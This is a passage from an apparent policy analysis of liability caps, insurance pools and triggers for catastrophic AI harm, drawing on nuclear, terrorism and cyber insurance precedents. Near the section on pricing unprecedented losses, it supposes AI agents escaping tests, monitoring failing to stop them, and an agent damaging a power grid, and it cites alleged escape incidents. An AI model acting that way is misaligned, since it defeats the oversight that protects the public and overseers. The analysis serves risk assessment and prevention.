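Another way to keep the incentive is to pay victims first and recover the money from the responsible company afterwards, as the 1976 swine flu law allowed. Similarly, under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the injured person and can then claim against whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. A fund for AI could do the same, and would have better lawyers and more time than most victims, but it could recover no more than the responsible company owned.

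## How much of the expected loss each regime charges to the developer

Critics of liability caps argue that a cap makes a company less careful because it reduces what the company stands to lose. Trout replies that no company can lose more than it owns, so a cap set above that amount doesn't reduce its possible loss. By this reasoning, a cap weakens incentives only for companies that own more than the cap. A worked example illustrates this and also shows that sharing costs equally in a pool can weaken incentives more than the cap does.

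### The developer's share

The earlier example of a judgment-proof firm had only one size of accident, but a real developer faces many. Let *L* be the harm its systems do to outsiders in a year, *A* its assets, and E[ ] an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A strictly liable developer without insurance pays the smaller of *L* and *A*, so its share of the expected loss is:

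share internalized = E[min(*L*, *A*)] / E[*L*]

In *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), Heyes and Liston-Heyes calculate a nuclear operator's expected liability the same way, but use the legal cap instead of the company's assets. Once the harm exceeds the cap or the company's assets, the company has too little reason to stop an accident already under way, for example by shutting down a profitable service to halt its agents.

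Suppose a developer's models have a 1 percent chance each year of causing $5 billion of harm and a 0.1 percent chance of causing $100 billion. The expected annual loss is $50 million from the smaller accident and $100 million from the larger one, for a total of $150 million. The developer has $20 billion in assets and is one of five identical companies. Assume that victims can prove their claims, that insurance premiums equal expected payouts, and that each premium tracks the developer's own risk. The last assumption is optimistic, because in 1987 a nuclear reactor's safety performance could lower its premium by at most 20 percent or raise it by at most 30 percent.

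Under strict liability without insurance, the developer pays for all of the $5 billion accident but only $20 billion of the $100 billion one. Its expected cost is $50 million plus $20 million, or $70 million a year, which is 47 percent of the expected loss.

In a nuclear-style pool, a $0.5 billion policy pays first, the five developers share the next $13 billion equally, and nobody owes anything for losses above $13.5 billion. The policy costs the developer $5.5 million a year. The developer also owes the pool $0.9 billion after its smaller accident and $2.6 billion after its larger one, which add $9 million and $2.6 million to its expected annual costs. Its total expected cost for its own risk is therefore $17.1 million a year, or 11 percent of the expected loss.

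Under a launch-style scheme, insurance pays the first $0.5 billion, the government pays the next $3 billion, and the developer owes the rest. The developer would pay $1.5 billion after the smaller accident and lose all its assets after the larger one. Including the premium, its expected cost is $40.5 million, or 27 percent of the expected loss.

**A flat levy.** Extra risk costs the developer nothing.

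Under a **correctly priced fee**, the developer pays the full $150 million expected loss, and would pay $300 million if its risk doubled. Setting the fee correctly requires knowing the risk.

For the developer's own accidents, the pool charges it $52.9 million a year less than strict liability does. The cap accounts for only $6.5 million of that difference, and the developer's four rivals would pay the other $46.4 million. The developer expects to pay the same amount toward their accidents, so its total bill is $63.5 million a year, nearly as much as under strict liability. A bill of that size might discourage a company from entering the industry, but a member that eliminated its own risk would save only $17.1 million a year unless it could also make its rivals safer.

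The launch-style scheme mainly weakens the incentive to prevent the smaller accident. The developer bears 40 percent of that loss under the scheme and all of it under strict liability. In the larger accident, the developer loses everything it has under either rule.

Suppose a precaution costs $8 million a year and halves the chance of the $100 billion accident, which reduces the expected harm to outsiders by $50 million a year. The precaution would save the developer $10 million a year under strict liability and slightly more under the launch-style scheme, so the developer would buy it under either regime. In the pool, the developer would save only $1.55 million a year and would not buy it.

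### Poorer and richer developers

The comparison depends heavily on the developer's wealth, so the table repeats it for a company with $2 billion and for one with $131 billion, the amount Anthropic had on hand when it filed its draft prospectus in October 2026. Each figure in the table is the yearly charge for the developer's own risk.

| Regime | $2 billion in assets | $20 billion in assets | $131 billion in assets |
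|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | $22 million (15%) | $70 million (47%) | $150 million (100%) |
| Nuclear-style pool | $16.5 million (11%) | $17.1 million (11%) | $17.1 million (11%) |
| Launch-style scheme | $22.5 million (15%) | $40.5 million (27%) | $117 million (78%) |
| Flat levy | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Correctly priced fee | $150 million (100%) | $150 million (100%) | $150 million (100%) |

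The first three regimes charge the developer with $2 billion nearly the same amount. Insolvency already removes most of its incentive, so a cap or a public guarantee reduces that incentive only slightly further. Only developers with less than about $1.45 billion would face a higher charge under the pool than under uninsured strict liability.

The regimes still differ greatly in how much victims of the poorer developer would receive. After the $5 billion accident, they would get $2 billion under strict liability without insurance, but full compensation under the pool or the launch-style scheme.

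The critics of caps are right about the developer with $131 billion. Strict liability would make it bear the whole expected loss, and the pool would cut its share to 11 percent.

Under Trout's proposal, which caps liability at $20 billion and requires insurance up to that cap, every developer in the table would pay $70 million a year. That is more than three times what the poorest developer would pay under uninsured strict liability, and less than half of what the richest would pay.

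All these percentages depend on how likely the worst accident is, so nobody can work them out for a real developer without some estimate of that probability. If the chance of the $100 billion accident were 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, strict liability would charge the developer that has $20 billion only 24 percent of the expected loss, and the pool would charge it 4 percent. If that accident were impossible, strict liability would charge it 100 percent and the pool 28 percent.

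The formula also leaves out a reason a nearly judgment-proof company might take more care. The economist Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that such a company can use money that would otherwise go to its victims to pay for safety, which makes safety cheaper for the company. But Trout notes that this matters little for rare accidents, because the company would probably have kept the money.

Studies of environmental harm support the prediction that companies with little to lose take less care. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower found that environmental outcomes improved after Texas made oil and gas producers put up financial security against damage. Many of those producers were small, so the finding applies more directly to a startup than to Google.

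### Evidence from nuclear power on caps and care

The nuclear industry has had both a cap and equal sharing for decades, but evidence on how they affect safety is limited. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, used an economic model to estimate how retrospective premiums would affect one safety decision. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told operators to install computer displays and other systems to help staff handle an emergency. It set no common deadline, so operators had some freedom to wait for prices to fall.

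In the model, a typical operator facing the $5 million retrospective premium of the time would install the systems after 3.81 years. Raising the premium to $65million, still shared equally, would shorten this by less than three months, to 3.58 years. But if the operator also got a 30 percent discount on the $65 million for installing the systems, it would install them after 1.65 years. Linking the premium to each reactor's safety therefore had far more effect than making everyone's premium 13 times larger.

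The model assumes that managers maximize profit, that the systems reduce the chance of an accident by a tenth, and that operators cannot pass the retrospective premium on to customers. Its exact dates are not very reliable, but it supports the point that equal sharing gives each member little reason to reduce its own risk. A Senate bill in the mid-1980s would have let the commission charge less for less hazardous reactors, but Congress kept the equal shares.

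In the 1990s, the City of Toronto and others went to court to challenge Canada's nuclear liability cap of C$75 million per accident. Ralph Winter, an economist testifying for the challengers, cited an internal memo from the power company Ontario Hydro as evidence that the company had some discretion over safety even under regulation, and looked for alternatives to spending more on it.

Winter concluded that the cap made an accident more likely, but he could not say whether by 13 or 35 percent. The economist Anthony Heyes, who quoted this testimony in the magazine *Regulation* (2002), agreed that a cap weakens incentives but found little or no hard evidence of how much. He added that regulators can prevent some of the damage by limiting operators' opportunities to cut corners.

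### What the nuclear cap is worth

Economists have also estimated the annual subsidy that the American cap gives a reactor operator, and their estimates differ enormously. They define the subsidy as the extra amount the operator would pay each year to insure against all the harm an accident might do.

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year | Liability limit at the time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
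| Dubin and Rothwell (1990) | $60 million, then $22 million | $560 million, then $7 billion | Insurance premiums and an official worst-case probability |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) | $13.3 million, then $2.3 million | $560 million, then $7 billion | The same, with a correction |
| Congressional Budget Office (2008) | About $600,000 | About $10 billion | Engineering studies of accidents |

*Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) estimates the subsidy that nuclear operators receive because their liability is capped. Dubin and Rothwell used the premium for operators' first $160 million of cover to estimate expected losses in that range, and took a probability for the worst case from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They fitted a curve between the two to estimate the losses above the cap. The subsidy fell after 1988 because Congress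 raised the cap, leaving less harm above it.

*Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 1998), a comment on Dubin and Rothwell's paper, found that it had overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. The policy paid the first $160 million of any accident, however large, but Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that it covered only accidents with total damage below that amount. Small accidents alone then had to account for the whole premium, so their curve included too many accidents.

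The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008) calculated the subsidy from engineers' estimates instead of insurance premiums. It took the chance of a fatal accident from a study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and inferred injuries and property damage from a study of the Limerick plant near Philadelphia. It counted each death as $5 million of liability and each injury as $2.5 million. The resulting estimate was less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new nuclear plant.

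The office warned against treating this as a precise estimate. It described an accident causing $500 billion of damage about three times in every 100 million years, which gives an expected cost of $15,000 a year, not $600,000. Its published figures don't explain the difference.

A rough check using operators' own figures still gives a subsidy well below $1 million a year. Their worst case for the Fermi 2 plant exceeds today's cap by about $41 billion. If the chance of that accident is less than 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected cost above the cap is less than about $410,000 a year. However, operators benefit from low estimates, and this calculation counts only one kind of accident.

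Much of the remaining disagreement is about how likely accidents are. Dubin and Rothwell noted in 1987 that reactor insurance premiums implied a chance of a serious accident at least 30 times as high as the regulator's estimate. Either the insurance was very expensive to administer, or insurers thought reactors were much more dangerous than the regulator did.

Heyes later described both academic estimates as unreliable, including the one he co-authored. The method assumes that insurers know the true risk and that their prices reflect it. Heyes doubted that anyone at an insurance company knew the true risk, and thought the true subsidy might be ten times his estimate.

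His work with Liston-Heyes on Canada shows how sensitive the method is to the assumed probability and cost of the worst accident. Changing only those assumptions moved the estimated subsidy from C$0.67 million to C$208 million per reactor each year. The operator bore about a sixth of the expected damage in the most optimistic case and less than 0.1 percent in the most pessimistic. A similar calculation for AI would have even less data behind it, because insurers sell little AI catastrophe cover whose price could serve as a starting point.

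These estimates also compare the cap with full insurance, not with what would happen if Congress repealed the cap. In the worked example, the pool leaves $86.5 billion of the largest accident unpaid. The expected unpaid loss is $86.5 million a year, all of which this method would count as a subsidy. But even without the cap, the developer with $20 billion and no insurance would leave $80 billion unpaid.

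Geoffrey Rothwell, who helped produce the highest estimate, similarly argued in a 2002 paper that the act protects the public better than ordinary liability, according to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. He is probably right about compensation, but that doesn't show that the operator has enough reason to be careful.

### Expecting a rescue

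A developer may also expect the government to bail it out. Trout calls the resulting drop in caution "charity hazard" and argues that it requires both a disaster large enough to force an emergency response and an industry too important to let fail. Catastrophic AI risks could meet the first condition, and officials of both American parties increasingly describe the industry in terms that fit the second.

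Suppose the developer with $20 billion thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the government would protect its shareholders from losses in the $100 billion accident. Its expected cost under strict liability would fall from $70 million to $60 million, and its share of the expected loss from 47 percent to 40 percent. If it were certain of a rescue, its share would be 33 percent.

A government could help victims without weakening the developer's incentives, provided it also took the shareholders' entire stake in the company. The company could keep running under new ownership. Japan's rescue of TEPCO took only part of that stake from existing shareholders. Governments can also help in less obvious ways. Trout mentions emergency services, cheap loans and government contracts, any of which could leave taxpayers paying some of the cost.

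American officials have denied that they would rescue AI companies. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI infrastructure, then said that the company was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, responded that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other American developers would replace any that failed. That exchange was about bad investments, so Treasury Secretary Bessent's later rejection of a liability shield is more relevant to accidents.

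These statements do not bind a future administration in an emergency. Sacks's argument is also weaker if thousands of businesses depend on the failed company's models and can't switch quickly. But a disaster might make voters want to punish the industry instead of rescuing it. Trout thinks a backlash would partly rule out a bailout, so a developer that fears a backlash has less reason to count on being rescued. The government gave BP little lasting financial help after the Deepwater Horizon spill, although BP relied on federal emergency services.

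### Could frontier developers pay?

Trout used company finances from mid-2025 to assess which developers a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt. That figure is roughly the most insurance a single company can buy. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay the liability. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, earned about $100 billion in 2024.

Trout considered the startups much more vulnerable. Mistral, a French developer, was worth about $6 billion. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year, and Trout thought a $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt it, though it might raise the money. OpenAI was worth $300 billion on paper but had reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024. Its survival would have depended on whether investors put in more money after the accident or tried to withdraw theirs.

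Trout judged Elon Musk's company xAI safer, partly because of Musk's personal fortune. But victims would receive that money only if Musk had guaranteed xAI's debts or chose to pay.

Anthropic's finances have since changed greatly, and with $131 billion on hand it could pay a $20 billion judgment more than six times over. An insurance requirement based on its 2025 accounts would therefore have been badly out of date within about a year. Any rule that depends on a developer's wealth would need frequent updates.

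Money on hand still overstates what victims could collect. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power may use up much of its cash before an accident, and suppliers might compete with victims for the rest. A startup's other assets are mostly software, reputation and skilled staff. An accident could destroy the reputation, and California law generally lets employees leave for a competitor. *A* in the formula should therefore measure what the company could pay after the accident, which may be much less than what it was worth the day before.

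The richest startup, with $131 billion, would also be judgment-proof if the larger accident in the worked example did $500 billion of harm instead of $100 billion. Under strict liability, it would then bear 33 percent of the expected loss instead of 100 percent.

Trout concluded that insolvency was not the main reason frontier developers take too little care, and that competition probably mattered more. Trout guessed that Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. The worked example gives this guess some support. OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, so even the full $150 million charge would have been about 3 percent of that.

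A small charge can still persuade a developer to take cheap precautions, such as the one that costs $8 million a year, but not to delay a model at a cost of billions of dollars. If the expected harm were $150 million, such a delay would not be worth its cost to society either. But the true risk may be much larger than the estimate behind the charge. A startup that needs its next model to keep investors interested may also worry more about running out of money this year than about a liability that will probably never arise.

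## Whether insurers can measure the risk and make developers safer

The worked example assumed that every premium reflected the developer's own risk. In practice, an insurer would have to work out which developers are dangerous and then get them to operate more safely. Nuclear power offers the best evidence that insurers can do this, and cyber insurance offers the best evidence that they often can't.

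### How insurers influence the companies they cover

After selling a policy, an insurer gains from every accident it prevents. The most obvious way to prevent accidents is to charge policyholders less if they take precautions. The insurer can also make them pay the first part of each loss, refuse their claims if they broke the policy's terms, and monitor what they do. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30 percent safer.

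Insurers can also make a precaution a condition of cover. This helps when nobody knows how much the precaution reduces the risk, because the insurer doesn't have to calculate a discount. Many cyber insurers, for example, require a company's staff to log in with a second proof of identity as well as a password. If the law made insurance compulsory, a developer that rejected its insurer's conditions could not operate, so the insurer would have nearly as much power as a licensing agency. CSIS notes that insurers don't answer to voters and need not consider any public interest beyond their own losses.

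Some insurers pay for safety research that no single policyholder would fund. American car insurers have funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety since 1959, and its crash tests have influenced car design for decades. One driver gains almost nothing by paying for a crash test, but insurers that cover most of the country's cars save on claims when all cars become safer.

### Berliner's nine criteria

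Insurers have to be willing to cover the risk before they can do any of this. In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the Geneva Association (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), applied them to companies' use of generative AI.

| Criterion | An insurable risk | Generative AI |
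|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses occur by chance, in a fairly predictable pattern | Failures are hard to predict, and their causes hard to check |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive the worst claim | One fault could disrupt many businesses (fails) |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | Fines and reputational damage can be very large (fails) |
| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to estimate | Data are scarce now but should become sufficient |
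| Information asymmetry | The insurer knows nearly as much as the policyholder | Insurers struggle to verify how a business manages its AI (fails) |
| Premiums | The price covers expected losses and customers can afford it | Uncertainty raises the price, perhaps beyond what small businesses can pay |
| Coverage limits | Policies pay enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
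| Public policy | Cover is consistent with society's values | Cover for harmful or biased content may be unacceptable |
| Legality | The law permits the cover and is reasonably settled | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

AI fails outright on maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. The Geneva Association singled out these three in its summary of the report (2025) and again when it reissued the summary in June (2026). CSIS lists the same three in one passage of its paper but mistakenly replaces average loss with loss frequency in another. Jia and colleagues call their ratings subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion.

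The ratings also apply to ordinary businesses, whose AI losses vary enormously. CSIS compares the C$812 that a chatbot's bad advice cost Air Canada with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Catastrophes caused by frontier developers would probably fail on loss frequency as well, because perhaps five companies would need the cover and a once-in-a-century disaster is too rare to produce useful statistics.

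Legislators could fix some of these problems. Capping what a policy pays would limit the insurer's loss, but victims would bear any losses above the cap. Compulsory insurance would prevent adverse selection, in which the riskiest companies are the most eager to buy cover and the safest don't buy it. Inspections would give insurers some of the information they lack. Even with these measures, insurers would have to set a price for a kind of accident that has never happened.

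### Pricing a loss without precedent

Insurers normally estimate future claims from past ones. For rare disasters they instead model how the damage would come about, as they do when they simulate hurricanes. An AI insurer could start with a list of scenarios and estimate each one's yearly probability, *p*, and its damage, *L*. If *C* is the most that the policy pays, then:

expected claims = *p*₁ × min(*L*₁, *C*) + *p*₂ × min(*L*₂, *C*) + …

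The insurer would add its expenses, the cost of the capital it must hold, and a margin for error.

Suppose a policy pays up to $2 billion and the insurer considers two scenarios. In one, which has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year, an agent destroys $1 billion of factory equipment. In the other, which has a 1 in 2,000 chance, a model helps terrorists release a disease that does $100 billion of harm. Expected claims are $5 million a year from the first scenario and $1 million from the second, for a total of $6 million. If the disease did $500 billion of harm, the total would stay the same, because the policy would still pay $2 billion. If the chance of the release were 1 in 200, the total would rise to $15 million. The insurer therefore needs to estimate the probability of a disaster that exceeds the policy limit, but doesn't need to estimate how far the harm would exceed it.

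Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want to copy for AI a Treasury exercise that mostly estimates how large losses would be. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack, and insurers estimate the damage and how much they and the government would each pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a cargo plane full of fuel over several data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives the exact location and assumes that cloud service returns within a week.

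Since 2017, all but the smallest insurers in the terrorism insurance program have had to take part, and at least 90 percent respond. More than 700 companies may have taken part that year, compared with 57 in the Lloyd's insurance market's 2023 scenario exercises. The whole program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. One attack it modeled, on nuclear power plants, caused more than $240 billion in losses.

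Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could spread much further than a terrorist attack, with one failure setting off others. They answer that insurers already estimate the costs of bioweapons and large cyberattacks, and that these costs would be similar whether or not AI played a part. That is a good reason to trust insurers' estimates of the damage, but it doesn't help insurers estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

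The exercise could also show each insurer how many of its customers the same event would harm. In an AI version, insurers would have to count the customers that depend on the same model. Few could do this today, because they collect little information about how their customers use AI, according to a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's market quoted by CSIS.

An insurer could estimate the probability of a catastrophe by breaking the scenario into steps. For an agent that escapes from a test and damages a power grid, the insurer would estimate how often agents escape, how often monitoring fails to stop them, and how often they then reach something dangerous. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that testers can attack a live AI system cheaply, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. Tests and records of near misses would be most useful for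 estimating the early steps. From the 80 or so incidents that California alleges, an insurer could get some idea of how often OpenAI's agents escape, but would learn almost nothing about how often an escape ends in disaster.

Trout also cites nuclear power as evidence that insurers can price a new danger well. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious accident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor runs, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. Trout considers the insurers' figure roughly right. If a serious accident means a meltdown, the record only partly supports this. American power reactors had run for a combined 500 years or so when Three Mile Island melted down in 1979, which fits the insurers' figure. They have since run for more than 4,000 years without another meltdown, which would be extremely unlikely if the chance were still 1 in 400. Either reactors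 became much safer, or the insurers had overestimated the danger and the accident happened early by chance.

Insurers have done worst with dangers they never considered. Life insurers include pandemics in their models, and Trout finds that they coped fairly well with COVID-19. They may also have been lucky, because the disease mainly killed older people, who tend to have less life insurance. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not expected long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Some believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts disagreed. A scenario exercise might therefore be useful even if its estimates were inaccurate, because it would make insurers check whether their policies cover the event.

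### Nuclear inspections and the fear of another accident

American Nuclear Insurers insures only nuclear risks. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on the results. Because it has no competitor for the liability policy that large reactors must have, it keeps the savings when its inspections prevent claims.

The operator of Three Mile Island had this insurance when the accident happened in 1979. Nobody knows how many other accidents the inspections prevented, but nuclear operators evidently thought they needed more than these inspections, because they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of that year. INPO inspects plants, grades them and shares good practices, and it relies mainly on peer pressure to get operators to improve.

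Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the mutual owned by power companies, also gives them a financial reason to satisfy INPO. It covers only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to decide whom to insure and at what price. NEIL mainly pays for damage to its members' own plants, so members want inspections that protect their property. A mutual that paid only for harm to outsiders would give its members less reason to welcome inspectors.

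Trout reports that critical safety incidents at American reactors have fallen by more than a factor of ten while output per plant has risen, and gives insurers much of the credit. The insurers' share is hard to establish because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also demanded new equipment after the accident, operators gained experience, and every company could see that a second meltdown might end the industry.

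The order of events suggests that fear mattered more than insurance. In 1975 Congress made operators share the cost of one another's accidents, but the operators created INPO only after one of them had an accident. INPO also relied on the regulator's power. According to Trout, it once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by leaking damaging information to the commission, which can revoke a plant's license.

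Fear of losing public trust can also make an industry secretive. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and embarrassing details about both companies began to emerge. The owner abruptly settled under pressure from other power companies, which wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

Fuel tanks provide cleaner evidence of what insurance does by itself. Michigan used to run a public fund that paid to clean up leaks from underground tanks at places such as gas stations. When the fund closed, tank owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. Yin, Kunreuther and White found in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011) that this change reduced leaks by more than 20 percent. However, those insurers covered thousands of similar tanks and could easily learn a tank's age and material, while no insurer can yet assess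 a frontier model so simply.

### What went wrong in cyber insurance

Cyber insurers faced a risk more like that of AI, because it changed quickly and was hard to observe. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that in more than two decades these insurers did little to make their customers safer.

The insurers began with very little data. Companies had to report stolen personal data but could keep most other attacks secret, and many did to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Attackers also kept changing their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. An unexpected surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums.

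Insurers also had trouble judging how secure a company was. Most relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details, such as how a company had configured its encryption. More thorough checks risked driving customers to a competitor. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security often got no discount.

Insurers learned less than they should have even from paying claims, because the lawyers they provided after an attack sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which defenses had been in place. A victim's lawyers might later use that information in court. Leaving it out protected the insurer from claims but made the next attack harder to prevent. AI insurers could be tempted to do the same, particularly under a negligence rule.

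Trout draws a more hopeful lesson from the same market. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya cyberattack, which cost insurers about $3 billion, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims and related costs. Many insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires. The low payouts show that insurers charged enough overall, but Trout acknowledges that they also reflect exclusions and low limits for catastrophes. Low payouts also don't show that anyone became safer, since an insurer can profit from careless customers by charging them enough.

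*The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), by Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham, identified a broader obstacle, which is that competitors can take the benefit of an insurer's safety work. If an insurer spends $20 million to help a developer build better monitoring, and this cuts expected claims by $8 million a year, the insurer must keep that customer for two and a half years to recover its money. But a rival that spent nothing can offer the developer a cheaper policy at the next renewal, so the first insurer may decide not to help. Schwarcz and Abraham accept that specialized insurers can do better. American Nuclear Insurers avoids the problem because it has no rival.

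### The case for regulating first

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should start with reporting rules rather than heavier liability. They praise a 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to disclose risks and safeguards. Congress did not order companies that run critical infrastructure to report major cyberattacks until 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that if it had done so twenty years earlier, insurers and regulators would now know much more about which defenses work. They admit that regulators would struggle as much as insurers to choose the right safeguards for AI, but a regulator can at least compel every company to hand over its data.

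Shavell gave a more general account of when to prefer regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He compared the two on four points:

- **Knowledge.** Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks and the available precautions.
- **Ability to pay.** Regulation works better when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for.
- **Chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Regulation works better when victims may be unable to identify the injurer or prove what caused the harm.
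- **Administrative cost.** Liability is often cheaper, because courts act only after harm occurs, while regulators must supervise everyone.

For AI catastrophes, the only factor that clearly favors liability over regulation is that developers understand their models better than any agency does. But a large enough accident would bankrupt them, and some victims would never learn which model had harmed them. The cost of supervision matters less than usual because there are so few frontier developers. Compulsory insurance would help developers pay, but it wouldn't help victims who can't prove their case. Shavell thought that society should generally use regulation and liability together, since neither is reliable alone.

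Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn against relying on disclosure alone and would also make developers pay for harm. Scientists have understood climate change for decades, yet that knowledge did little to reduce emissions where polluters paid nothing for them. Weil and Arnold add that insurance cannot replace liability, because an insurer that expects no successful claims has no reason to charge more for dangerous behavior.

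The two sides partly agree. Trout also wants mandatory disclosure, and Schwarcz and Wolff accept that liability can help with some AI risks. They disagree about how much a well-designed insurance requirement could add.

### A narrow, deep mandate

Trout argues that insurance reduces harm when companies have too little reason to be careful and the insurer has the means and motive to change that. Frontier developers have never experienced a catastrophe and are racing for customers, but an insurer does not share their hope of winning that race.

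Trout thinks even crude premiums could help. An insurer that can't judge a developer's precautions can still charge more to a developer that runs more or larger systems, which would discourage excessive activity. But a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size, as with the revenue-based premiums in cyber insurance.

How insurers assess the risk depends heavily on the design of the requirement. If the law made thousands of AI companies buy policies of about $100 million that could exclude catastrophes, insurers would compete on price and wait to learn about the risk from claims. Trout's narrower requirement would make each frontier developer carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, from insurers with a high rating for financial strength. With so much at stake on each policy, an insurer would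 have to assess the risk before it had claims data.

An insurer may also not want to sell cover for AI catastrophes. Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of it, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for a typical cyber policy. Trout expects the market to fail for limits well above $500 million. Trout and colleagues think limits in the billions are possible by 2030, but only if the industry works together on incident data, catastrophe models, safety standards and monitoring.

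Trout prefers a mutual owned by the developers it insures, which could borrow engineers from its members and would keep the benefits of its safety research. If developers refused to form one, the government could make insurers cover them through a joint underwriting association, a pool like American Nuclear Insurers. Trout expects the association to charge higher premiums than a mutual and do less to prevent harm.

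Either body would work better under strict liability. Because courts consider industry practice when they judge negligence, a single insurer could keep claims down by keeping the whole industry's standards low. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm even if developers had met those standards, so it would have more reason to raise them.

Two billion dollars may also be too little. The firm with $1 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing $50 billion of harm would pay $2 million a year for a $2 billion policy if the premium just covered expected claims. It would also expect to lose $1 million a year of its own money. A precaution that removed the risk would save the firm $3 million but cost $10 million. The firm would need more than $9 billion of cover before the precaution paid for itself. If all members of a mutual were in this position, they would have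 a financial reason to vote against requiring the precaution.

The result could be different at the price insurers quoted to Trout. If 6 to 10 percent applied to the full $2 billion, the annual premium would be $120 million to $200 million, and a 10 percent discount would more than cover the cost of the precaution. But the insurer would first have to recognize that the precaution worked.

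## Which events count and who in the supply chain answers for them

Trout's mandate would make developers insure against named catastrophes, so someone would have to decide whether an accident was one of them. Every special regime needs a trigger, a rule defining which events it covers. It must also specify who pays, which could be the developer or the deployer (the business that uses the model).

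### Four triggers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the most exact trigger. Price-Anderson insurance covers any nuclear accident, but operators lose their main legal defenses only after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which must meet two tests. First, people outside the plant must have faced a high dose of radiation, such as 20 rem to the whole body (more than 30 times what an average American receives in a year), or the accident must have heavily contaminated land outside the plant. Second, the accident must have done substantial damage. Five deaths or hospitalizations from radiation within 30 days would be enough, as would $5 million of damage off the site.

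Three Mile Island did not meet the first test, because the commission ruled in 1980 that too little radiation had reached the public. No court can review such a ruling. The operator could therefore still raise its legal defenses, and in 1996 a federal appeals court dismissed some of the illness claims because the plaintiffs had missed Pennsylvania's two-year deadline.

Under the terrorism insurance program, the Treasury secretary decides whether to certify an attack and must consult the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security. The attack must be violent or dangerous, cause more than $5 million of insured losses, and be part of an effort to coerce the public or the government. The Treasury has never certified an attack, not even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Many business policies excluded only certified attacks, so the lack of certification helped some companies that had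 turned down terrorism cover.

The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program covers only acts intended to coerce the public or the government. It would not apply if an AI agent shut down a power grid during an ordinary task, because the shutdown would not be an attempt at coercion. The Government Accountability Office warned in 2022 that even a catastrophic cyberattack by people might not qualify.

| Trigger | Who decides | What must happen | What changes |
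|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary nuclear occurrence | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | High radiation or contamination off the site, and substantial damage | Operators lose most legal defenses |
| Certified act of terrorism | Treasury secretary | A coercive attack with more than $5 million of insured losses | The government may share insurers' losses |
| ARCH Act | A court | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Developers are strictly liable |
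| Trout's critical AI occurrence | Not specified | A catastrophic loss, or an event that easily could have caused one | Developers alone are strictly liable, up to a cap |

Three of the ARCH Act's four thresholds are numbers, but the Future of Life Institute set no number for the fourth, disruption of critical infrastructure. A court would have to decide, for example, whether six hours without power in one city was "significant." The decision could greatly affect the penalty, because the bill limits civil penalties to $5 million per violation except in infrastructure cases, where it sets no limit.

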